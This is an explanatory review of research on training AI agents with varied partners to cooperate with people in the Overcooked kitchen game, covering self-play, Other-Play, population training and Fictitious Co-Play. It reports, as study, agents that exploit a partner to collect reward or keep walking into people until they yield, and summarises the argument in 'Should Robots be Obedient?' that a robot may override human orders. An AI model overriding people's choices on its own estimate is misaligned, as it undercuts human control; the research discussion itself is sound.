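# Training AI agents with varied partners so that they cooperate well with people

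## Cooperating with a partner one has never met

Two cooks share a kitchen whose floor is a narrow ring. Their work takes them back and forth between opposite corners, and they cannot walk through each other. They never collide if they both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. If they go in opposite directions, they block each other and cannot make soup until one turns back. Researchers call such a choice a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if both players use it.

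Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced this kitchen in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, as part of a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. They built this version to test how well agents trained with copies of themselves play with people, and it has since become a common test for training AI agents to cooperate with a person they have never met. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means they play the game many times and shift their behaviour towards whatever earned reward. Each round needs a partner, and people are slow and expensive, so the partner is usually another program. An agent that practises only with copies of itself tends to settle on one convention, such as moving clockwise, and may never learn what to do when a partner comes the other way. One proposed remedy is to train the agent with many different simulated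 partners, called the partner population. The agent that trains with them before it meets strangers is called the cooperator.

### The game in symbols

The usual mathematical description is a two-player Markov game. At each time step *t* the game is in some state, which consists of where the cooks stand, what they hold, and what is in the pots. Each player observes all or part of the state and picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the two actions, which is what "Markov" means. Each step also yields a reward *r*ₜ. In a common-payoff game both players receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

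A partner's mistakes can hurt an agent even when the two share a reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent plays safe and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In a common-payoff game, the agent expects 8 points because it counts on its partner to make the best move, but the partner errs and both get 1, the lowest possible score. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out a second difference in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. All optimal policies are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games, while two optimal policies for a cooperative game can be useless together.

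A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the player has observed so far. Let *a* and *b* be two policies, with *a* controlling the first player and *b* the second. Their expected return over a game of *T* steps is

S(*a*, *b*) = the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹*r*ₜ₋₁, where the last reward is from step *T* − 1.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, S(*a*, *b*) is the pair's average total score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) assumes for simplicity that S(*a*, *b*) = S(*b*, *a*), though its method does not need this. The two values can differ a good deal in a kitchen that gives the cooks different jobs, so careful experimenters report both.

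Three more definitions follow from S.

- Self-play is training an agent by having it play with copies of itself. It searches for a policy *a* that makes S(*a*, *a*) high.
- Cross-play pairs agents that come from separate training runs. It measures S(*a*, *b*) for an *a* and a *b* that have never met.
- A best response to *b* is a policy *a* that makes S(*a*, *b*) as high as possible. A best response to a population *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ maximises the average of S(*a*, *b*₁), …, S(*a*, *b*ₙ).

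Some invented numbers for the ring show how self-play and cross-play scores can differ. Suppose a pair that walks the same way delivers ten soups and a pair that clashes delivers none. Self-play will find either "always clockwise" or "always anticlockwise", and each scores ten with its own copy. If separate training runs produce the two directions equally often, cross-play averages five. Treutlein and colleagues give the same arithmetic for robots that learn to swerve left or right, where robots from separate runs crash half the time. Now suppose a third policy waits a moment to see which way the partner sets off, then goes the same way, and delivers one fewer soup because of the delay. It scores nine with either partner. With a clockwise partner, "always clockwise" does better, scoring ten. But in a population split evenly between the two directions, the policy that waits averages nine,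 while each fixed policy averages five. This is the basic case for training with varied partners, since watching the other cook improves the score only when the other cook might do different things.

### Overcooked and its five kitchens

*Overcooked* is a commercial game with many recipes. The research version has only onions, dishes and soup. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. A player can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with the tile in front of them, for example to take an onion from a dispenser or put one on a counter. Dispensers never run out. Carroll and colleagues scored games of 400 steps, where a total of 200 points means ten soups delivered. During training, they also gave agents small extra rewards for useful steps such as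 putting an onion in a pot, which they gradually reduced to zero.

Other teams changed details of the game. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), players cook tomatoes instead of onions, and games last 540 steps between agents and 300 steps, or one minute, with people. Raw scores from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, or layouts, and most later work uses the same ones.

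Cramped Room is a single small space where the cooks easily bump into each other, so the main difficulty is movement. Asymmetric Advantages puts one cook in each of two rooms. In one room, the ingredients are far from the pots and the serving area is close, while the other room has the reverse layout. The pair does best if one cook mainly fills the pots and the other mainly delivers. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can travel in either of two directions.

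Forced Coordination also has two rooms, but neither cook can make a soup alone. One cook can only pass ingredients and dishes across, and the other can only cook and serve what arrives. The cooks cannot collide because they are in separate rooms. In Counter Circuit, each cook could do the whole job alone by walking around the counter. Passing onions across it is faster, but a pair has to discover that, and a cook who leaves an onion on the counter gains nothing unless the other picks it up. Cooks who walk face the same choice of direction as in the ring.

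The five kitchens call for rather different things, so an average over all of them can hide a failure in one. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic problem with the game. It traced most failures with new partners in the standard version to poor state coverage, meaning that the partner brings about situations the agent never met in training and handles badly. The researchers consider this a cruder problem than a clash of conventions, and they judge the standard game unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. If they are right, an agent that does well with new partners in that version may do so only because it met more situations in training. Their replacement adds chance events and information that only one player has, and they report that covering every situation in training is not enough to coordinate well in it.

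### Programs that stand in for people

Testing every new agent with real people would take too long, so researchers build models that imitate them. The standard method is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the actions people took in recorded play. The input is a description of the game state, the output is a probability for each of the six actions, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. Training does not use the score. The model can then control a player in the kitchen by sampling actions from these probabilities.

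Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing each layout over the internet, discarded very poor games, and kept between 12 and 17 games per layout. They divided these at random into two sets and trained a separate model on each. One model was available as a training partner, and the other was the human proxy, which stands in for a human partner in simulated tests. The split matters because testing an agent with its own training partner would only show how well it had learned that partner's quirks.

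These imitations are rough. Some got stuck repeating one action or walking into each other indefinitely, so the researchers added a rule that makes a model act at random once it has stood in the same position for three steps. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average person on the first three layouts, but much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The models also do not learn during a game, whereas a real person who keeps bumping into an agent works out its habits and steps around it, as Carroll and colleagues saw in their trials. Scores with a human proxy are easy to obtain, but on the two harder layouts they are weak evidence of how well an agent would play with people.

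### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Work on unfamiliar partners is older than the cooking game. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that can join unknown teammates without prior agreement, a problem they called ad hoc teamwork. Their main example is pick-up football, where a good player joins a group of strangers, perhaps without a common language, and quickly sees whether the side lacks a goalkeeper. The teammates are competent at the task, but they may be old machines or other people's programs, and the designer can change only the one agent.

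The paper also proposes a test for comparing two agents. The evaluator draws a team from a pool of possible teammates, making sure the team can do the task to a minimum standard. The evaluator then removes one member at random, puts each candidate agent in the empty place in turn, and records the two scores. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. With two cooks, this amounts to averaging S(*a*, *b*) over the partners *b* in the pool. The result depends on who is in the pool, so a claim that an agent is good with strangers applies only to a particular range of strangers.

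*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) allows teammates to learn as they go and to have their own goals, as long as these do not conflict with the common task. Much of this research concerns what the agent can work out while playing, for example by Bayesian inference over a list of teammate types.

Zero-shot coordination started from a different scenario, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues described in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Several designers each build an agent separately, like car makers whose vehicles will meet on the road. They can agree beforehand on a learning method but not on the strategies it produces. The agents then meet once, with no time for further learning. Crucially, each designer can assume that the partner was also built to coordinate with strangers.

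A game with ten levers shows how much that assumption matters. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine at random. Treutlein and colleagues ask what an agent should do if its partner comes from a population of such self-play agents. The agent can do no better than guess among the nine, which gives an expected score of 0.11. It would score nothing with the tenth lever, since no partner in that population pulls it. But if both players know that the other is also looking for a choice that strangers can agree on, they both pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out, and score 0.9.

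A human partner fits neither description exactly. People are not trained through self-play and have not agreed on a learning method. They also bring habits from outside the game, like keeping to one side of the road, which the abstract lever problem is designed to exclude. The ad hoc description seems closer, since it takes the teammate as given, although Hu and colleagues reported a preliminary result that their agents scored better with people at the card game Hanabi than self-play agents did. Later authors distinguish the two less strictly. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all rewards are identical, and Strouse and colleagues use the two names for one problem. The Overcooked studies use "zero-shot coordination" broadly, to mean cooperating with any new partner without having practiced together.

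### Following, deferring or merely coping

Strouse and colleagues trained their cooperator with partners whose policies stayed fixed, so only the cooperator adapted. They write that agents trained this way are "prepared to follow the lead of human partners", which is a stronger claim than that the agents score well with more people. Practice with varied partners may teach an agent to follow a human or to defer to one, or it may only teach the agent to cope with more conventions.

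An agent is *following* when it fits in with its partner's observed choice because doing so raises the shared reward. The policy in the ring that waits, looks and goes the same way is following. An agent shows *deference* when it gives way to a human's choice because the human made it, even where the agent's own estimate of reward favours another course. An agent that merely copes does neither. It might have learned to back out of any collision, regardless of who is in front of it or which way they are going, and it could still score respectably with both kinds of partner.

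In the ring, following and deference often look the same from outside. Suppose an agent carrying a dish to a finished soup by the shorter way round meets a person coming towards it. If the person will not move, the agent has to step back to get anything delivered, and it may simply be following. If the person would have moved aside a second later, holding its ground would have earned more, and an agent that expects this but steps back anyway is deferring. Carroll and colleagues describe an agent, trained with a behaviour-cloned human model, that tended to take whichever route suited the human's choice when it carried onions. By these definitions, that looks like following. When it carried a plate to the pot, it kept to the shorter path even with a person in the way, which is plainly not deference.

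Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) formalized the contrast in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a human knows what is valuable but sometimes gives bad orders, and a robot has to infer what is valuable from those orders. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the human's preferences and does whatever is best on that estimate. If its model of the human is correct, an ideal version of the second robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better when the human is not perfectly rational. Any such gain requires disobeying some of the time. The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about, so the authors recommend that robots err on the side of obedience.

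Nothing in Overcooked training corresponds to that last worry. The designers fix the reward in advance at 20 points a soup, and the cooperator learns to maximise it. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known and fixed reward and that their agents are not designed to infer human preferences in general. Training a cooperator to raise S(*a*, *b*) encourages it to follow when following produces more soup, but gives it no reason to defer when deferring produces less. An agent can therefore score highly with people by following or merely coping, so high scores are very little evidence of deference. To test for deference, an experimenter would need games in which the person picks the slower plan and the agent could earn more by ignoring that plan.

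## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people

In the game with ten levers, where a match earns 1 point on nine of them and 0.9 on the tenth, self-play ends on a choice that a stranger could not predict. Suppose an agent pulls lever *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and a match on that lever is worth *r*ᵢ points. Its partner is a copy with the same probabilities, so pulling lever *i* earns *r*ᵢ*p*ᵢ on average. Training starts from random settings, which leave the probabilities close to 0.1 but not exactly equal. If lever 4 starts at 0.12, pulling it earns 0.12 on average, against about 0.10 for the other levers worth 1 point and 0.09 for the tenth. The agent shifts towards lever 4, and so does its copy, which raises the average score for pulling lever 4 further. Eventually both pull it every time and score 1.

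In a game used by Hu and colleagues, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays less. An agent trained with a copy of itself learns to choose one of the nine, because its copy will choose the same lever. Nothing in the game favours any one of the nine, so agents from two separate runs match with a probability of only 1/9. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random starting points, self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

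Agents can develop stranger conventions in longer games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers. Agents that have practised only together can give a hint a second meaning. One of Hu and colleagues' self-play agents hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) examined recorded *Overcooked* games of separately trained self-play agents and found distinct conventions there too.

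### Other-Play: removing the arbitrary choice

Training with varied partners is one response to this problem. Hu and colleagues proposed another, Other-Play, in which the agent still trains with a copy of itself but cannot rely on the copy to make arbitrary choices the same way.

The method uses the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of the states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. If a robot has to reach the middle of a square room, for example, swapping left and right everywhere gives the same problem. In the lever game, the nine levers that pay 1 can trade places in any order, but the tenth has no equivalent. Instead of S(*a*, *a*), Other-Play looks for a policy *a* that makes this quantity high:

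the average of S(*a*, φ(*a*)) over all symmetries φ.

The training program draws a separate random relabelling for each player at the start of every game. Both players use the same network, but one player's "lever 4" may be the other's "lever 7".

Let *p* be the probability that the agent pulls the tenth lever. However it divides the remaining 1 − *p* among the other nine, random relabelling spreads its partner's choices evenly over them. The expected score is therefore

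(1 − *p*)²/9 + 0.9*p*².

This equals 0.11 when *p* is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when *p* is 1. The best policy is therefore always to pull the tenth lever, and two designers who both use Other-Play will find it without agreeing on it beforehand.

Hu and colleagues used the fact that swapping the colours in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the size, structure and random start of the networks. Some agents also learned to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard. The highest possible score in Hanabi is 25.

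| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play plus Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play plus prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play plus both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered the agents' scores in games with themselves and raised their scores with unfamiliar partners sixfold. But the prediction task alone did slightly better than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task encourages agents to act on what a hint literally reveals, which makes them less likely to develop private codes.

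Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Yet the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random start. Agents built to the same design can evidently play well together and still confuse people, so a good cross-play score between such agents is weak evidence of how well they will play with people.

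Other-Play is limited to exact symmetries that the designer knows and supplies. Two directions around a kitchen may be equally fast, but flipping the floor plan is a symmetry only if it puts every pot and dispenser where there was already one of the same kind. Moving a single dispenser can break the symmetry without making either direction better. Private codes can also survive if they treat all the labels alike. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which shuffling the colours does not prevent.

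The theory behind Other-Play also needed fixing. Hu and colleagues argued that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. Treutlein and colleagues call this proof informal, and they restate the problem precisely as finding the best learning algorithm to recommend to players who share no labels for the game's parts.

The most serious limit for work with people is what these methods assume about the partner. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that methods of this kind are designed to avoid specialised conventions and fail with partners who use them. A person faced with ten real levers might pull the leftmost one. An agent that always pulls the tenth would then score nothing, unless the tenth was also the leftmost. People have conventions of their own, so an agent working with them needs some way to recognise and join a convention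 it did not choose.

### Why a teammate's mistake costs more than an opponent's

Self-play produced some of the best-known successes in AI, including programs that beat the strongest human players at Go without playing against people in training. This worked because self-play offers guarantees in competitive games like Go that it doesn't offer in cooperative ones.

When self-play converges, it reaches an equilibrium, which means that neither player can score more by changing its own policy alone. In a zero-sum game, the opponent can hurt the agent only by gaining itself. Since it can't gain by playing differently, the agent will score at least as well against any other opponent as it did in training. In a common-payoff game, the players share one score, so a partner who plays differently from the training partner can't raise the agent's score but can lower it, and the equilibrium doesn't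 limit how far it can fall.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games in which the agent moves first and the human replies. In the competitive game, the human's mistake gave the agent 7 points instead of the 3 it expected, but in the cooperative game, the human's mistake left it with 1 point instead of 8. The agent would have done better in the cooperative game by predicting how a real person was likely to reply and avoiding a branch where a mistake loses so many points.

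Carroll and colleagues describe how the same thing can happen in a kitchen when one soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. Given the layout, it is best for the person to fetch the onion while the agent delivers the soup. But the person is near the dishes and will probably pick one up. An agent that assumes the person will play perfectly heads for its own dish dispenser, so both cooks fetch a dish for one soup and nobody brings the onion.

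In 2019, some agents trained by self-play and similar methods seemed able to cooperate with people, because they had played well on mixed teams in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suggested that these agents may have been so good individually that the teams won without much coordination. Carroll's team designed the kitchens in their cooking game to make coordination itself difficult.

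### Carroll and colleagues' agents

Their paper compared agents trained only with other programs to an agent trained with a model of human play. For the human data, the researchers kept only recorded games, each around 1,200 steps long, in which two people scored at least about as much as one person could alone. They cloned five versions each of the training model and the human proxy, then picked one of each by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher. They did this because real people would probably play better than a copy of them.

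The self-play agent practised with a copy of itself. A second agent came from population-based training, in which three agents practised in every pairing. After each round, the program replaced the worst performer with a copy of the best and slightly altered the copy's learning settings.

The third agent, which the paper labels PPO_BC, trained with the cloned human model. The training treated the model as part of the kitchen, acting according to fixed probabilities. Unexpectedly, in most kitchens, an agent that started with a competent human model learned to let the model do the cooking and collected the reward. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the human model. They could skip self-play in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can earn anything without the other.

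They tested all three with the human proxy, along with the cloned model itself acting as the agent. For comparison, they trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy, so it had practised with the exact partner it would meet. A pair that includes a clumsy cook will deliver fewer soups whatever the other cook does, so they used the gold standard to estimate how many soups were possible with that partner.

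The self-play and population agents scored very well with agents like themselves. With the proxy, they struggled to match even the cloned model, which had been trained only to copy people, not to earn reward. Both kinds of agent fell well short of the gold standard, so the proxy's poor play could not explain the whole drop. The human-model agent came closer to the gold standard than either of them.

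Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison in two kitchens with planners, which are programs that search for a good sequence of moves instead of learning one. A planner designed for a partner that follows the best joint plan did well with a copy of itself and badly with the proxy, apparently in large part because human-like play was much slower than the plan required. A planner given the proxy's exact behaviour did well, but one given the other cloned model did much worse because the two players often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The researchers had removed all randomness from the cloned models to keep the search manageable, so nothing could break a loop once it started. Using a human model can therefore hurt performance if the planner relies on it as an exact prediction.

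### The trial with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played all five kitchens with just one of the three agents. The human-model agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some cases it did significantly better than pairs of people had done together.

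An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, found a significant difference among the three agents (F(2,224) = 6.49, *p* < .01). In separate comparisons, the human-model agent did better than the self-play agent (*p* = .01) and the population agent (*p* < .01).

The evidence is a little weaker than these figures suggest. The 224 reflects the number of games, not people, and each person played up to five games, so the observations are not independent. The researchers also left out 41 games. In some, the participant did nothing or the game was cut short. In many others, people stood watching the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. An analysis of all the data gave F(2,250) = 4.10, which the paper reports as *p* < .01, but this F value corresponds to a *p* of about .018. In that analysis, the advantage over the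 population agent remained significant, but the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (*p* = .06).

The human-model agent's lead was also smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to people's ability to learn during a game, which can let them succeed with a self-play agent where the cloned model would fail. People have less need to adapt to an agent that already accommodates them. The comparison with simulation is rough because the team improved its training settings after the trial and updated only the simulated results.

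The researchers also found that the two cloned models predicted the participants' moves fairly well, while the self-play and population policies predicted them poorly. An agent trained with copies of itself has adapted to a partner who moves as it does, and these participants moved differently. The human-model agent had less of an advantage in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the cloned model imitated people poorly.

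### One pot, and a cook who will not move

Carroll and colleagues watched the games for habits that might explain the scores, and they present their observations as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, while people used both. The agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. During the agent's training, a soup in the top pot had always meant that its partner was about to collect it.

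In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually allowed for only one direction of travel at each stage of the work. People had no fixed preference, so they often met an agent head-on, and the agent kept walking into them until they gave way. In Cramped Room, these agents likewise always delivered soup by stepping right and then down, even when a person was blocking the square on the right. Going down first would have taken one more action but avoided the blocked square.

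An agent trained with a copy of itself has little need to learn another route, because the copy never blocks its way for long. The agent stops learning when training ends, so the shared reward does not correct this during a game with a person. Only the person can adapt, so the person is always the one who gives way.

Strouse and colleagues later found the same habits in other agents. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". In kitchens with two pots, people used both almost equally, while self-play agents strongly preferred one. Agents that the team trained with a cloned human model also strongly preferred one pot, although Carroll and colleagues had seen their human-model agent use both, depending on the situation. Training with a human model therefore does not reliably produce that flexibility.

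### Why a population that trains together converges

Population-based training did not help, because the partners were learning too. Carroll and colleagues had expected it to help, since each agent had more than one partner.

In the ring example, two agents that walk the same way deliver ten soups, and two that walk opposite ways deliver none. If a share *q* of the population walks clockwise, a clockwise agent averages 10*q* soups and an anticlockwise agent averages 10(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.6, these averages are six and four. An anticlockwise agent therefore gains by switching, and each switch increases the advantage of walking clockwise. An even split is possible, but any imbalance will grow. In a population of three, at least two agents must walk the same way. If the third walks the other way, it clashes with both and delivers nothing, so the program replaces it with a copy of a better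 agent.

While the population is still mixed, training rewards an agent for watching its partner. An agent that waits to see which way the other cook sets off delivers nine soups with either kind of partner, which beats always walking clockwise as long as fewer than nine in ten partners walk clockwise. But the agents' own learning tends to make the population uniform. Once nearly everyone walks clockwise, an agent that waits delivers one soup fewer per game, so training discourages waiting.

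Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pick Your Battles* that agents which all train against one another share a single objective, which does not encourage them to behave differently. In a small game with three winning strategies, 15 agents moved through the space of strategies together when they trained against the whole group, but diverged when each trained only against itself. Their games were competitive, but Strouse and colleagues apply the point to common-payoff games, where they say population play produces agents "not so different from self-play".

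Hu and colleagues found that agents trained as a group developed conventions that outsiders didn't share. They trained two groups of four Hanabi agents, drawing partners at random within each group, and the two groups came to give colour hints quite different meanings. Pairs from the same group averaged over 23 points. Pairs from different groups still scored well, averaging about 20, but only because the agents seldom used colour hints. The researchers found the agents hard for a person to play with.

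Training in a larger population may still help. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents together, while Carroll and colleagues trained three. With human partners, the agents from the larger population delivered about as many soups as agents trained with a cloned human model, though people preferred the latter. The two teams also used different learning algorithms and networks, so population size may not explain the better result.

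Agents trained in separate self-play runs are under no pressure to adopt the same conventions. An agent that walks clockwise loses nothing if an agent in another run walks anticlockwise, because the two never meet. Each agent cooperates poorly with unfamiliar partners, but the group as a whole keeps both conventions.

### Human-like partners or just more situations?

Carroll and colleagues suggest another explanation for their result. A cloned human model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so it goes to places and leaves objects where a trained agent would not. An agent that practises with it therefore sees a wider range of situations. This variety might be what helps the agent, regardless of whether the model resembles a human.

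They thought it unlikely that unfamiliar situations caused the failure, for two reasons. First, population-based training should have exposed agents to more situations, yet its agents failed in much the same way. This is weak evidence, since three agents that converge on one way of playing may add very little variety. Second, and more convincingly, a planner works out its moves from whatever situation it is in, so no situation is unfamiliar to it, yet the planner that assumed a perfect partner still did badly with the proxy. A wrong expectation about the partner can evidently cause failure on its own. But the planners ran in only two kitchens, and their failure does not establish why the learned agents failed.

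A trial with 25 people in Coordination Ring gives some support to the view that conventions matter. Sarkar and colleagues, who ran the trial, examined the situations in which the right move depended on the convention in use. The convention that plain self-play had found was suitable in half of these situations, and an agent needed to know other conventions for the rest. However, Gessler and colleagues later found that poor coverage of situations accounts for most failures with new partners in the standard game.

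Carroll and colleagues accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and they proposed training one agent on arbitrary kitchens to find out. They reasoned that an agent that cannot memorise a route for each floor plan might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the ones people use. Other researchers have since run such experiments.

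## Fictitious Co-Play: training against frozen partners of several skill levels

Agents trained in separate self-play runs can learn different conventions, so they can serve as varied partners for another agent. Strouse and colleagues built a training method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), on this idea. They first train a collection of partners, then train one cooperator to do well with all of them.

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with partners that differ in skill as well as convention, because the agent may later be paired with an expert or with someone still learning the controls. The partners come from independent training runs, which produce different conventions, and include copies saved earlier in each run, when they were less skilled.

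### The two stages

In the first stage, Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents by self-play. The agents had the same network design and differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights. Each run lasted a billion time steps, with a checkpoint saved every ten million. The researchers kept three of the 100 checkpoints from each run: the untrained network, the finished agent, and the checkpoint whose score was closest to half the finished agent's. This gave them 96 partners. Using the earlier checkpoints required no extra training.

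The second stage trains the cooperator, a new network that starts from scratch. Before each game, the program draws a partner at random from the 96. Only the cooperator learns from the game, while the partner's weights stay frozen. Training searches for the policy *a* that makes this average as high as possible:

(1/96) × the sum of S(*a*, *b*) over all 96 partners *b*.

The cooperator is therefore a best response to the population. The word "fictitious" comes from fictitious self-play, a method for competitive games in which agents train against their own past versions so that they don't cycle through strategies that beat one another.

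Because the objective is an average over partners, a convention affects the cooperator only if enough partners use it. In the ring example, a matching pair makes ten soups, a clashing pair makes none, and a cook who waits to see which way the partner walks gets nine. Suppose the partners are only the 32 finished agents. If four of them walk anticlockwise and the rest walk clockwise, always walking clockwise averages 8.75 soups, so waiting is better. If only three walk anticlockwise, always walking clockwise averages about 9.06, so it is the best response despite the clashes with those three.

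FCP does not ensure that different seeds learn different conventions. *PopGen* (2026) found that FCP's training partners in *Overcooked* mostly concentrated on fetching onions, and that the resulting cooperator scored zero with the worst of its unfamiliar partners. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) measured the effect of such an imbalance in a matching game whose self-play runs favoured some conventions. Choosing training partners so that each convention, rather than each agent, was drawn equally often raised the cooperator's score by up to 40% with partners spread evenly over the conventions.

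### What the earlier checkpoints add

To find out which kind of variety helped, Strouse and colleagues trained three other versions of the cooperator. One trained with only the 32 finished agents. Another trained with partners that differed in network design as well as seed, with eight agents for each combination of wide or narrow layers, with or without memory. A third combined both changes.

The researchers then paired every version with partners it had not trained with: a human proxy, five untrained networks, and 60 self-play agents that varied in seed, design and amount of training. The table gives the average number of soups per game across all five kitchens.

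| Test partner | Full FCP | Finished partners only | Full FCP plus varied designs | Finished partners only, varied designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints cut the score with the human proxy by more than half, and the score with untrained partners fell from 8.6 to 1.0. A cooperator that has practised only with fully trained, competent partners apparently never learns to manage when the other cook does nothing useful. Varying the network designs added nothing with the checkpoints but helped somewhat without them, possibly because a small network, or one without memory, plays less well. Varied designs would then be a weak substitute for varied skill.

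Removing the checkpoints also reduces the number of partners from 96 to 32, which could by itself lower the score. Another experiment makes this unlikely. The team varied the number of self-play runs, kept three checkpoints from each, and tested the cooperators with the human proxy. Cooperators trained with 12 partners from four runs averaged 8.4 soups, far above the 4.7 for those trained with 32 finished partners. The average rose to 9.1 with eight runs, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32, then levelled off, with 10.4 for 64 runs and 10.8 for 128. Going from four runs to 32 therefore added about two soups, whereas adding the earlier checkpoints to 32 runs added about six.

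An untrained network has no plan to follow, so the rise from 1.0 to 8.6 soups with such partners must come from coping with them. That rise therefore doesn't support the claim that FCP agents follow their partners. Training with clumsy partners may also help by showing the cooperator more situations, as Carroll and colleagues suggested of their cloned human model.

Gessler and colleagues found that wider experience of this sort can help even without varied training partners. They let separately trained agents play together, saved every tenth situation, and then trained each agent by self-play in games that began from the saved situations. With partners from other runs, the average score rose from 96 to 198 points in Coordination Ring and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination. They did not test FCP in these kitchens, so their results don't show how much of the checkpoints' benefit comes from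 wider experience, but they make that explanation plausible.

The self-play agents and untrained networks used to test FCP had new seeds, but they came from the same kinds of training run as FCP's own partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) likewise takes training partners of different skill from intermediate checkpoints and builds its test population by the same procedure. Success with such test partners shows little about how well an agent would cooperate with partners produced in other ways. With the human proxy, which is a better test, FCP outscored even an agent that had trained with a cloned human model. FCP also had the highest average score in the team's later trial with 114 people.

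### Does a frozen partner force the cooperator to adapt?

Strouse and colleagues argue that because frozen partners do not adapt to the cooperator, it must learn to adapt to them, which prepares it to follow a person's lead. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) similarly describes the variety of conventions and skill levels in FCP as a way to force the cooperator to adapt to humans.

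The cooperator can adapt in two ways. During training, its weights change to suit the population, and because the partners are frozen, only the cooperator changes. During a game, its weights are fixed too, so it adapts only if its behaviour depends on what its current partner does. Following a person requires this second kind of adaptation, which freezing the partners does not guarantee.

As an illustration, suppose two players repeat the lever game for ten rounds, choosing among nine equal levers and scoring 1 point whenever they match. After each round, both players see what the other pulled. One player, the partner, picks a lever at random at the start and never changes it.

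An agent that also never changes has a 1/9 chance of having picked the same lever as its partner, so its expected score is 10/9, or about 1.1 points. An agent that guesses once and then copies the partner's last lever can expect 1/9 of a point from the first round and 1 point from each of the other nine, or about 9.1 in total. If the training population consists of stubborn partners spread evenly over the levers, no policy can do better than copying, because the first round is pure guesswork. The argument is therefore right that stubborn partners reward an agent for adapting to them.

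The agent can copy its partner only if it knows what the partner did in the previous round. If it neither sees nor remembers that, it has a 1/9 chance in every round and its expected score is again 1.1 points, however varied its training partners were. In a kitchen, some of this information is on screen, because a cook's position and direction are visible, and an agent with memory has more. Strouse and colleagues gave their cooperator a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. It needed one partly because it saw only the seven-by-seven square of cells around itself.

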